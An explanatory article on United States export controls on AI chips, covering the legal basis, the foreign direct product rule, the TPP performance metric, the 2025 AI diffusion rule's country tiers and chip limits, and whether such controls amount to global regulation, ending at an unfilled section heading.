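# United States chip export controls as unilateral global regulation of AI

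## How can one country's export rules bind companies in other countries?

The US government uses chip export controls to decide who abroad may obtain the most powerful AI chips and, increasingly, what they may do with them. The controls began in October 2022 and were aimed at China. A year later the government extended them to several dozen other countries, and in January 2025 it adopted the AI diffusion rule, which would have set conditions for nearly every country. It stopped enforcing that rule after four months. A further rule, in force since 19 November 2026, again imposes conditions on companies in third countries, meaning countries that are neither the United States nor targets of its arms embargoes. No treaty requires these rules. The United States can attach terms to the sale and use of AI chips almost anywhere because the chips are American designs or depend on American technology.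 How far those terms amount to global regulation of AI is disputed, and the answer depends partly on technical points of law.

### Licences and the 2018 Act

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular transaction, naming the item, the buyer and the use. Most American exports do not need one. When the law requires a licence, the seller applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, which consults other departments and then refuses the sale, approves it or approves it with conditions. The conditions are the part of licensing that most resembles regulation, because a foreign buyer has to accept them to get the goods.

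The authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, summarises the Act's main provisions. The President may regulate exports of technology and other items, along with certain high-risk activities of Americans, and must do so mainly through the Commerce Department. Commerce may require a licence to export items on its Commerce Control List, and also to reexport or transfer them once they are abroad.

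The Act covers transactions by foreign persons as well as Americans if the item is subject to US jurisdiction, and it leaves BIS to decide most of what that phrase means. It also exempts BIS from much of the usual procedure for making federal regulations, so BIS can put a rule into force on the day of publication and take comments afterwards, as it did in November 2026.

### How the rules follow a product abroad

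BIS exercises this authority through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An item is "subject to the EAR" if BIS has jurisdiction over it. Whether a transaction needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. For example, a pencil made in Ohio is subject to the EAR but can go almost anywhere without a licence.

The Export Administration Regulations cover everything located in the United States and every item of US origin, wherever it is. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, as it stood in April 2026, they also cover foreign-made goods with enough controlled American content and certain foreign-made products of American technology. They exclude published software and technology, with narrow exceptions.

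An item remains under US jurisdiction after the first foreign buyer takes delivery. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and the final destination counts even if the goods pass through a port on the way. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. A company that keeps a controlled machine in the same room but puts it to a different use may therefore have made a transfer, and may need a licence for it.

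The *de minimis* rule applies to foreign-made products that contain American parts. For most destinations, such a product is not subject to the EAR if controlled US content makes up 25% or less of its value. For a few embargoed destinations, such as Iran, the limit is 10%. A German machine worth $100,000 with $20,000 of controlled American parts would therefore be subject to the EAR if shipped to Iran, but not if shipped to most other countries.

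For some products, BIS has set no minimum, so any controlled American content brings them under American rules. This applies to certain equipment for making advanced chips, but BIS waives the provision if the exporting country has put the same equipment on its own control list. Japan did so in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024.

A typical AI chip is made in Taiwan and may contain no American parts, so its origin and content may not be enough to bring it under US export rules. BIS therefore relies on the foreign direct product rule. In April 2026 the regulations contained eleven versions of this rule, aimed at different products and targets. The version for AI chips has a product test and a destination test.

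A foreign-made chip meets the product test if it is powerful enough to fall under certain entries of the control list and American technology played a specified part in making it. The chip may itself be the product of listed technology or software subject to the EAR, or it may come from a plant in which a "major component" is the product of listed US-origin technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. One such machine can bring all of a factory's AI chips under BIS's jurisdiction, even if the machine was made outside the United States.

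In November 2024, according to *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the destination test covered chips bound for certain groups of countries, or for Chinese-owned and similar companies anywhere. The diffusion rule extended it to every destination. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) calls it a major development that BIS kept this worldwide scope in November 2026 while removing most of the rest of the diffusion rule. BIS now has jurisdiction over an AI chip travelling from Taipei to Paris, although it ordinarily requires no licence. It could require one by amending the licence requirements alone.

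Those requirements depend partly on the destination, and BIS sorts destinations into country groups. Group A:5 contains close partners. Group D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 covers those that raise missile technology concerns, and D:5 covers those under arms embargoes, including China. BIS also moves countries between groups. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026) removed Cambodia from D:5 in February, after the State Department ended its arms embargo on the country. In July the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates from D:3 and D:4 to A:5, which made more licence exceptions available to companies shipping there.

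Other requirements depend on the recipient or the use. The Entity List names companies and institutions that sellers need a licence to supply with specified items. Another requirement, which the law firm Crowell & Moring dates to 17 November 2023, covers advanced chips for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. It applies wherever the company operates, including, for example, to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Frankfurt.

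End-use controls usually apply when the seller has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. The regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, so avoiding questions does not protect a seller. BIS can also notify a single company that particular foreign-made goods are subject to the EAR and need a licence. It may do this orally, but must follow with a written notice within two working days.

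### Why AI chips are within reach

Nvidia and AMD, both based in California, design most of the AI chips sold outside China. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them. Chip designers everywhere use software from the American firms Synopsys and Cadence, and TSMC's factories use deposition, etching and inspection machines from three other American firms, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. The most advanced lithography machines come from ASML in the Netherlands, but an ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes their light source.

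A company in London or Seoul that designs its own AI chip and has it made at TSMC is therefore in much the same legal position as Nvidia. A factory that used no American equipment, software or know-how would be in a different position, which is one reason China is trying to build such factories.

BIS has also made manufacturers do some of the checking. According to the law firm Covington, under a January 2025 rule manufacturers must treat logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) made with roughly a 16-nanometre or finer process as controlled data center chips unless they can show otherwise. They can do so, for instance, with a performance statement from a designer that BIS has approved. TSMC therefore has to know a good deal about its customers before it ships their chips.

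### Measuring a chip

To separate AI chips from the processors in phones and cars, the regulations use total processing performance (TPP). The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these operations make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The factor of 2 is there because the industry usually counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers, and if a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

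The fastest version of Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, can perform about 494.7 trillion of these operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 2 × 494.7 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits the rate doubles and the bit length halves, so the TPP is the same. The headline speeds in Nvidia's data sheet are twice as high because they assume a shortcut for data with many zeros, which the formula leaves out.

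The main threshold for control is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, with a lower threshold for chips that have high performance for their area. The H100's TPP is more than three times the main threshold. TPP can also be added up across chips, which makes it useful for setting limits on whole data centers. A server with eight H100s has a TPP of about 127,000, and a thousand H100s have 15.8 million. BIS uses TPP to relax controls as well as to impose them. The law firm Pillsbury reports that a January 2026 rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below a separate ceiling.

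### The China controls of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced licence requirements for advanced chips going to China, for computers containing them, and for items intended for Chinese supercomputers. The bureau said it was concerned about China's military modernisation. Its test for which chips were covered combined processing power with the speed of a chip's links to other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower links.

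The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), most of which took effect on 17 November 2023, removed the link-speed test. It also extended the licence requirement to more than forty countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and to companies with headquarters or parents in D:5 countries or Macau. BIS said the package closed loopholes, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A Chinese company unable to import an H100 might otherwise have bought one through a distributor in the Gulf, or installed it at a subsidiary abroad. Companies in some third countries thus needed American permission fourteen months before the diffusion rule, because Chinese companies might obtain the chips there.

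### A server from Taiwan to Malaysia

Suppose that in December 2026 a Taiwanese manufacturer builds a server containing eight H100s and sells it to a Malaysian-owned data center company, which later resells it. No American company is a party to either sale.

The foreign direct product rule made the chips subject to the EAR when TSMC produced them. Their delivery to the server manufacturer in Taiwan is an in-country transfer, which needs no licence on account of the destination but would need one if the manufacturer had a Chinese parent. The chips remain subject to the EAR once they are installed in a Taiwanese server, because the rule expressly covers chips that will go into a computer bound for any country.

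The shipment to Malaysia is a reexport, and the manufacturer needs a licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced this requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that chips sent there are more likely to be diverted. A buyer with a US parent company would be exempt, subject to reporting. In November 2024, this rule on foreign-made chips did not cover an ordinary sale from Taiwan to a Malaysian-owned company.

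If the manufacturer ships without a licence, the 2018 Act allows a civil fine of up to $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a $300,000 server, the maximum is $600,000. A wilful violation is a crime, with fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling foreign-made drives to the Chinese company Huawei in breach of another version of the foreign direct product rule.

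Seagate had large operations in California, however. A Taiwanese company with no staff or assets in the United States has less to fear from a fine, but it can still lose its supply of American products. BIS can issue a denial order, which bars a company from dealing in items subject to the EAR and bars others from supplying it with them, or it can place the company on the Entity List. The Chinese telecommunications firm ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks of a denial order in April 2018, and BIS lifted the order only after ZTE had paid a $1 billion penalty and put a further $400 million in escrow. A denial order would cut a server manufacturer off from Nvidia chips. The threat binds a foreign company only while it needs American products, but it does so even if the company's own government considers such reach unlawful. Complying with a conflicting local law does not excuse a breach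 of the American one.

The Malaysian company comes under the same rules when it resells the server. A sale to another Malaysian-owned company is an in-country transfer and needs a licence. A sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur also needs one, because of both its location and its parent company. Shipping the server to China would be a reexport to a D:5 country and would need a licence too. A company that sells without a licence faces the same fines and loss of supply as the Taiwanese manufacturer.

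Liability can also extend to people who were not party to the sale, because the regulations forbid anyone to finance, store, use or service an item knowing that a violation has occurred. Applied strictly, this rule could force a data center to switch off chips it had bought in good faith. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told bona fide data center operators, in guidance of 31 May 2026 on chips for Chinese-owned companies, that they did not have to stop using or servicing such equipment for the time being.

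The Malaysian company might instead keep the server and rent it over the internet to a customer in China. For years BIS did not treat this as an export. Wiley, another law firm, recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that under an advisory opinion of January 2009, providing computing capacity fell outside the EAR, and that BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. The November 2026 rule narrows that exemption only above 12 million TPP, or about 95 servers of this kind.

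## When does an export control count as global regulation?

American law limits what the Malaysian company in the example above may do with its server, even if the company never deals with an American firm. Whether that makes the law global regulation depends first on whether it is an embargo or a regulation. An embargo aims to deprive an adversary of goods, so the adversary's companies cannot earn a licence by behaving better. A regulation sets rules for how companies behave and lets them have the goods if they comply.

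Export licensing can work as an embargo or as regulation. After BIS extended its licence requirement to the United Arab Emirates in 2023, the Emirati technology company G42 spent months negotiating for Nvidia chips. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025), G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft, and Washington granted licences in return. G42 got the chips by changing how it did business, as a regulated company would. Even the controls on China stopped being a pure embargo in January 2026, when BIS opened some sales to case-by-case review.

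### Four tests

A chip control counts as global regulation if it is general, if it governs conduct inside third countries, if their governments have not consented to it, and if the threat of losing supply enforces it. Most existing controls meet only some of these conditions, or meet them only in part.

A general rule sets published criteria in advance for a class of companies or countries, so that those affected can adjust. The conduct test separates rules about where a chip may go from rules about what its owner does after delivery. A limit on the number of chips a country may import affects its industry but does not restrict how owners use the chips. A duty to guard the building where the chips are kept, or to screen customers, governs what owners do and resembles what a domestic regulator might impose.

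Consent here means the consent of governments. A data center company can agree to licence conditions without the state where it operates having any say in them. If that state signs a treaty or puts the same items on its own control list, as Japan and the Netherlands did with chipmaking equipment, the United States is no longer regulating alone.

Cutting off supply can affect companies that American fines cannot reach, but it works only if the buyer has no other supplier. Edward Fishman argues in Foreign Affairs that a country needs a near monopoly to control a chokepoint, not just market leadership. He puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at more than 85%.

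A severe export control can still fall short of regulation. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, recount that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent the AI developer Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Access abroad to the more widely used model resumed on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. Allied governments had not consented to the measure, but it was closer to a short embargo on the rest of the world than to regulation. Foreign users lost access without having broken any rule, and the letter addressed a single company, followed no published criteria and set no terms that an ordinary foreign user could meet.

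### Power from the size of a market

Two well-known theories of how one government's rules spread abroad start from the size of its market, which gives it power over those who want to sell there. In a 2007 Cato Unbound essay summarising his book *All Politics Is Global*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner argued that governments that regulate large markets write the rules that others follow. He counted two such powers at the time, the United States and the European Union. In his account, agreement among the great powers is necessary and sufficient for effective global governance of an issue. They agree when the gains from common rules outweigh the burden of changing their existing rules. Otherwise each promotes its own standard, and other countries split between them.

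If China now counts as a great power in this sense, Drezner's theory implies that the United States cannot set global rules for AI chips while China rejects them. The likely result is two sets of rules, each backed by a group of countries. Drezner lists unilateral, extraterritorial measures among the tools of great powers, but as a way to build regional spheres of influence. One of his cases suggests that dominating production may not be enough to set global rules. The United States dominated the production of genetically modified crops and still could not change European policy on them. The case is only partly comparable, because Europe could do without those crops more easily than a data center company can do without Nvidia's chips.

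The legal scholar Anu Bradford disagrees with Drezner about the need for agreement. She argues that one power's rules can become global even during a great-power dispute, because companies that must meet the strictest standard somewhere often choose to meet it everywhere. She named this process in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) and restated the argument in *Exporting Standards* (2014). She gives five conditions. The regulator needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and a preference for strict ones. What it regulates must be unable to move away, which is usually true of consumers but not of capital. And companies must find it cheaper or easier to follow one standard than several. The effect fails when the market is unimportant to a company. European rules on recycling cars changed what Korean and Japanese manufacturers did but had little influence on American ones, which sold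 almost no cars in Europe.

Bradford distinguishes this process both from treaties and from "unilateral coercion", in which one jurisdiction imposes its rules by threats or sanctions. By her definitions, a chip control backed by loss of supply is coercion. However, *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, calls the Brussels effect itself a form of coercion, because it relies on extraterritorial enforcement and on other countries' dependence on trade. In practice, though, a manufacturer that ignores European rules loses its European sales but can still sell at home, while a Malaysian data center company that ignores American rules loses the chips it needs at home.

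Bradford's conditions still help predict how far American rules will spread beyond what the law requires. An operator might apply American security terms at all its sites because one system is cheaper than two, and then ask its own government to impose the same terms on local rivals. Or it might apply them only to its Nvidia chips and run Chinese chips in the next building without those terms. The G42 deal suggests that American officials do not want to leave that choice to the operator.

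### Power from control of a hub

A theory based on control of networks fits a seller's power better. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that global flows of money, information and goods tend to concentrate in a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by joining the hub that others already use. A state with jurisdiction over a hub can exploit it if the state's own laws and agencies allow it to. It can then watch what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

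One of their two cases is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks. It served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977, and about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Together, the United States and its European allies could use SWIFT to gather information and to exclude banks. On the internet, by contrast, the United States could gather information but lacked suitable institutions for making its companies cut off other countries. The 2026 letter to Anthropic suggests that export law now partly serves that purpose.

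For AI chips, the hubs are Nvidia's designs, TSMC's factories and the machines inside them. The foreign direct product rule provides the jurisdiction, and BIS is the agency that administers it. The theory implies that American rules can bind third countries whether or not China agrees, but only while buyers cannot bypass the hubs. Farrell and Newman contrast this with oil, which has too many suppliers for any one state to control the market. They also expect states that fear exclusion to look for ways to escape American control, most plausibly through American allies, which already control some of the hubs or could build alternatives.

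Recent work addresses both halves of the theory. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centers outside the United States, ranks export controls as the furthest-reaching American lever over AI abroad, ahead of legal claims on American companies that run data centers in other countries. It adds that the controls depend on continued American dominance in key parts of the chip supply chain. Woodward and Rogoyski apply the chokepoint idea to AI models and draw a parallel with satellite navigation. Because Washington could deny others its GPS signal, Russia, China and even Europe, an American ally for decades, spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems.

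### Joining without gaining

Even if third countries sign agreements with the United States on chips, that may not settle the question of consent. Lloyd Gruber argues in *Ruling the World*, as summarised by the bookseller Powell's, that countries can join an arrangement voluntarily and still end up worse off than before it existed. They join because its beneficiaries have "go-it-alone power", meaning that many of them would gain from the arrangement even if the losers stayed out. Gruber (2009) adds, in *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, that some states can remove the status quo from the options open to everyone else.

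The argument is easy to state with three outcomes for a third country. Let S be its position before the controls, J its position if it accepts American terms, and O its position if it refuses them. In an ordinary bargain the country joins because J is better than S. In Gruber's case the order is:

S > J > O

A country may prefer its earlier position and still join, because that position is no longer available. Its signature shows only that it prefers joining to staying out. Under the diffusion rule, according to the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, most governments could double their country's limit on chips by committing to align their own export controls with American security standards. The rule itself had created that limit. Judging whether a government has consented in any strong sense requires asking whether it could have refused and kept what it had before.

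Gruber's argument also depends on the United States being better off with the controls even if others refuse to join, which is less certain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the chip controls as a regime that began largely unilaterally and that allies later joined, as Gruber would expect. But it also says that the regime relies on Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, so the United States may not be able to maintain the controls alone for long. Harithas (2025), writing about the diffusion rule for the think tank CSIS, calls it naive to presume that the countries left out would accept permanent subordination, and says they might form a bloc rather than act separately.

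### Where the predictions differ

If Chinese firms began to export large numbers of chips as good as Nvidia's, Farrell and Newman's account implies that American power over third countries would fall quickly, even though the American market would be as large as before. In Gruber's terms, O would rise, and governments that had accepted American terms would leave or ask for better ones. Drezner would expect two spheres in any case, so the new chips would mainly move the boundary between them.

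A repeal would also distinguish the theories. If Bradford's mechanism were at work, some American terms would outlive the rule that introduced them, because companies would have built them into their operations and other governments might have copied them into law. If compliance depended only on the threat to supply, it would end when the threat did. The end of the diffusion rule is a poor test because the government stopped enforcing the rule before its main obligations took effect.

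The theories also differ on how much a European objection should count. Drezner's theory gives the objection weight because the European market is large, whereas Farrell and Newman's would weigh it by how much chipmakers depend on ASML's lithography machines.

### Is China the real target?

The controls may have a narrower purpose than this suggests. They can be read as security measures aimed at China, with incidental effects on other countries. Third parties can undermine an embargo by reselling the goods, so the United States has to restrict them too, whether or not it cares how they run their data centers. Much of the record supports this reading. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes how Chinese companies such as Huawei could use other firms to buy controlled chips, or rent data centers abroad that held them legally. Fortune (2025) reported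 that the diffusion rule was largely meant to close such loopholes. BIS also gave the risk of diversion as its reason for the November 2026 licence requirement.

Others take the opposite view. The Regulatory Review's *The United States Regulates Artificial Intelligence with Export Controls* (2025) treats the diffusion rule as the American counterpart of the European Union's AI law, though it notes that the European law sorts uses of AI by risk and does not target particular countries. Fudan University, in Shanghai, sees a move toward a global licensing system in which a country may need White House approval to train its own frontier models.

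Motive alone cannot decide between the two readings. Bradford regards Europe's influence as largely a by-product of building its internal market, yet foreign companies still have to follow the rules. A control could therefore pass all four tests even if officials thought only of China. But motive does affect what to expect next, since a rule meant to stop diversion should be no broader than that purpose requires.

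The conditions themselves are the most direct evidence. Guards, customer checks and a ban on resale help keep chips from Chinese firms, but some terms of the diffusion rule are harder to explain that way. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the rule would have required the largest cloud companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, and some foreign applicants to promise not to use the chips to violate human rights. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* gives the rule two aims, to deny adversaries the means to build advanced AI and to keep most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries. The second aim is industrial and strategic policy toward the whole world, even if rivalry with China motivates it.

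Which countries a control restricts also matters. If diversion were the only concern, the strictest terms should apply where smuggling or Chinese rental of chips is most likely. The diffusion rule placed limits on Poland and the Baltic states, all members of NATO, that it did not place on France and Germany. This fits the narrow reading poorly, unless officials had evidence of diversion through the restricted countries. The short list of November 2026 fits that reading better.

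The loosening of the embargo on China offers a further test, because controls on third countries should loosen too if they only protect the embargo. Since January 2026 a Chinese company has been able to seek case-by-case approval for chips such as the H100, yet since November a Malaysian-owned company has needed a licence for the same chip. This suggests that the controls do more than protect the embargo but doesn't prove it, because approval for China comes with conditions that a purchase through Malaysia could evade. The evidence of regulation would be stronger if BIS refused a Malaysian buyer that had shown that no Chinese company could obtain or use its chips, or if BIS attached terms unrelated to that risk.

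## Whom did the January 2025 AI diffusion rule cover, and how many chips could they buy?

The AI diffusion rule applied to more countries than any other American chip control. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence for advanced AI chips going to any country, with exceptions and limits that depended on the buyer's location, its ownership and how much computing power it wanted. The rule let companies from 18 allied countries import as many chips as they liked. Most buyers in about 150 other countries would have shared a national allocation equal to about 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027. The rule excluded small orders from the allocation and set separate, much higher limits for data center companies that BIS approved in advance. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but BIS dropped enforcement before then.

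### Why BIS wanted a worldwide licence

The earlier controls were based on the judgement that military and intelligence services in China and similar countries could do harm with even a small number of advanced chips. The diffusion rule addressed the risk that companies elsewhere would assemble enough chips to train the most capable AI models, and that those models would then reach hostile governments or terrorists. BIS expected such models to help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, to support cyberattacks, and to strengthen military operations and mass surveillance.

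Training a leading model takes thousands of chips running for months and produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. BIS therefore controlled both large clusters of chips and the finished weights. The rule added no restrictions on access through apps or programming interfaces, so a hospital in Kenya could still use an American model over the internet.

BIS believed that sending chips or models abroad always carries some risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is reputable and the country is an ally with strong export controls. It cited public reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries. But a ban would have given up two benefits that BIS saw in exports. It held that foreign companies would find uses for AI that American ones would miss, and that American developers might need large clusters abroad to keep their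 lead.

BIS also argued that spreading the technology in stages would give people time to study the risks of each generation of models, and prepare safeguards, before the largest clusters and most advanced weights were all over the world. This aim is broader than keeping chips from China, and BIS described its task as "the regulation of the global diffusion of advanced AI models". The Carnegie Endowment likewise saw an attempt to set the export and security terms for the AI market. However, BIS defended the worldwide licence mainly as a way to catch diversion, since officials can see from an application where chips are going and who will use them.

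### The three groups of countries

The rule sorted countries into three groups, which commentators call tiers (for example, in the law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*).

Tier 1 consisted of Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The legal list also includes the United States.

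Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in group D:5, more than 20 in all, including China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela. BIS left its strict rules for them unchanged. Tier 2 included every country not in Tier 1 or Tier 3, such as Switzerland, Israel, Singapore, India, Brazil and Nigeria.

The rule split both the European Union and NATO between Tier 1 and Tier 2. Ten of the 27 EU members were in Tier 1, and the other 17 were in Tier 2: the three Baltic states (Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania), Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary, Austria, Slovenia, Croatia, Romania, Bulgaria, Greece, Cyprus, Malta, Portugal and Luxembourg. Of NATO's 32 members, 19 were in Tier 2: 14 of those EU countries (all but Austria, Cyprus and Malta), plus Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Türkiye.

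BIS gave two criteria for Tier 1. A country's government had to have taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and the country needed an "ecosystem" that would encourage companies to use advanced AI in the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. BIS did not explain how any particular country met or failed these criteria, and it gave no procedure for moving from Tier 2 to Tier 1.

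Concern about export controls alone can hardly explain the list. Poland, Portugal and India were left off it, although they were already in country group A:5, the group for close partners. The "ecosystem" criterion is vague enough to fit almost any choice. It is therefore hard to tell from the official explanation whether officials were thinking of smuggling, the size of a country's AI industry or diplomacy.

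A company's treatment depended on its ownership as well as its location. To buy chips under the exception for Tier 1, a company had to be in a Tier 1 country and have its headquarters and ultimate parent in Tier 1 or the United States. A Polish company's data center in Germany did not qualify, so it would have needed a licence. The text of the rule seems both to presume approval of such an application with no limit on quantity, because the data center is in Germany, and to allow approval only up to an allocation, because the company is Polish.

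The exception also restricted trade inside the European Union. A German buyer had to certify that it would not pass its chips to a company in Poland without BIS's permission, although the two countries belong to a single market.

### The limits in TPP and in chips

BIS set its limits in total processing performance (TPP). An H100 has a TPP of about 15,830, so dividing a limit by that figure gives the number of H100s it allowed.

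| Limit | Who shared it | TPP | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | One buyer, each calendar year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | All licensed buyers in a Tier 2 country | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Country allocation after a government arrangement | The same | up to 1,580 million | 99,800 |
| Approved national company, first quarter of 2025 | One company in one country | 633 million | 40,000 |
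| The same, last quarter of 2025 | The same | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| The same, last quarter of 2026 | The same | 4,272.75 million | 269,900 |
| The same, 2027 | The same | 5,064 million | 319,900 |

The limits for national companies are all exact multiples of 15,825 TPP, which suggests that officials started with round numbers of H100s, from 40,000 to 320,000, and converted them to TPP at that rate. Because the limits are in TPP, they would have covered fewer chips if the chips were faster. The country allocation, for example, would have covered only about 25,000 chips with twice the H100's performance.

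#### Small orders

Any buyer outside Tier 3 could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips per calendar year without a licence, unless its parent was from Tier 3. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) defines the buyer as the ultimate parent company, so a corporate group could not multiply its limit by ordering through subsidiaries. The chips had to come directly from the exporter, not through a distributor. The buyer had to certify that it was within its limit, and the seller had to tell BIS before shipping about 200 H100s or more. BIS planned to count only licensed chips toward a country's total, so these orders would not have reduced the national allocation.

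BIS described such quantities as well below what it takes to train the most advanced models. A rough calculation supports this. The threshold for the rule's control on model weights is a training run of 10^26 operations. An H100 can perform at most about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If the chips average 40% of that speed, the time needed is:

seconds = 10^26 ÷ (number of chips × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4)

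The training run would take nearly five years with 1,700 chips and about two months with 50,000, so a single company that obtained a whole country's allocation could have trained a model at the threshold. BIS accepted that companies in Tier 2 countries would develop models "short of the frontier", and it expected the frontier to advance because leading developers were planning clusters many times larger than those of early 2025.

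#### The country allocation

The 790 million TPP was a cumulative total for three years. BIS would have presumed approval for each application until the allocation was full and refused applications after that. Chips licensed before 2025 did not count towards the total, and chips that failed or left the country stopped counting. An applicant had to attach a purchase order, and a licence would usually have lasted only a year, so companies could not easily reserve a share for later. BIS set up a web page to show how much of each country's allocation remained.

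Every Tier 2 country had the same allocation, whatever its size. *The Parting Blow*, a summary by another law firm, ArentFox Schiff, points out that India would have had the same allocation as the Solomon Islands. India has about 1.4 billion people, and the Solomon Islands has fewer than a million.

A government could double this allocation through arrangements that, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), would align its efforts on export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. The regulations included a list for countries that had given the necessary assurances, but no country was on it at publication.

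#### Approved national companies

The highest fixed limits were for "national validated end users", companies that BIS had approved to run data centers in a particular country. Each company had a separate ceiling in each country, which rose from 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027. The ceiling applied to the total number of chips the company had installed there.

Chips at approved companies did not count toward the country allocation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the example of a company that first buys chips under licences, which use up part of its host country's allocation, and is later approved and gets its own limit. Several approved companies could operate in one country, and one company could seek approval in several countries. A Tier 2 country could therefore have more chips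 than its allocation of 50,000. In India, three approved companies at their limits could together have held almost 960,000 H100s in 2027.

BIS set the ceilings to keep each company's cluster about 12 months, or one generation, behind the size it expected the most advanced models to need. The ceilings applied even to companies that met every security condition. A rule meant only to stop resale to China would have had less reason to hold those companies back, so this is some of the strongest evidence in the text that BIS wanted to influence who could build frontier AI. The evidence isn't conclusive, because BIS also believed that some risk of theft remains at any site abroad, and a larger cluster is a more valuable target.

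### The other exceptions

Companies in Tier 1 bought chips under a licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, which set no limit on quantity. The buyer signed a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies based or located outside Tier 1 and the United States, or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models. The seller had to report the certificate to BIS only if the buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. According to *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* in the eCFR, the government's online text of the regulations, BIS amended the exception a day after publishing it. Some chips then qualified only if BIS had approved or authorised their designer.

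Another exception let private companies outside Tier 3 receive chips to develop, produce or store products containing them, provided that the finished goods went to customers outside Tier 3. A Malaysian factory, for example, could install H100s in servers and ship the servers to those customers, but it could not use the chips to train a model. Companies controlled by a foreign government did not qualify. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in a press release that the exception built on a temporary licence from October 2023 and would prevent supply chain disruption.

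BIS also extended an existing exception for chips that are powerful enough to be controlled but are neither designed nor marketed for data centers, such as the fastest gaming graphics cards. Under the rule, sellers could ship these chips without a licence to any country outside Tier 3, unless the buyer's parent company was from a Tier 3 country.

BIS created a "universal" approval for the largest cloud companies. A company from the United States or a Tier 1 country could use it to build data centers anywhere outside Tier 3, without a separate approval for each country. It could place at most 25% of its AI computing power in Tier 2 countries and at most 7% in any one of them. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Because these limits were percentages, companies with more computing power could place more of it abroad. A company with the equivalent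 of a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in India, which is more than India's whole allocation, and none would have counted toward that allocation. BIS allowed 30 days for a decision on a complete application.

With so many exceptions, BIS expected the rule to add only about 800 submissions to its paperwork.

### An Indian company that wants 20,000 H100s

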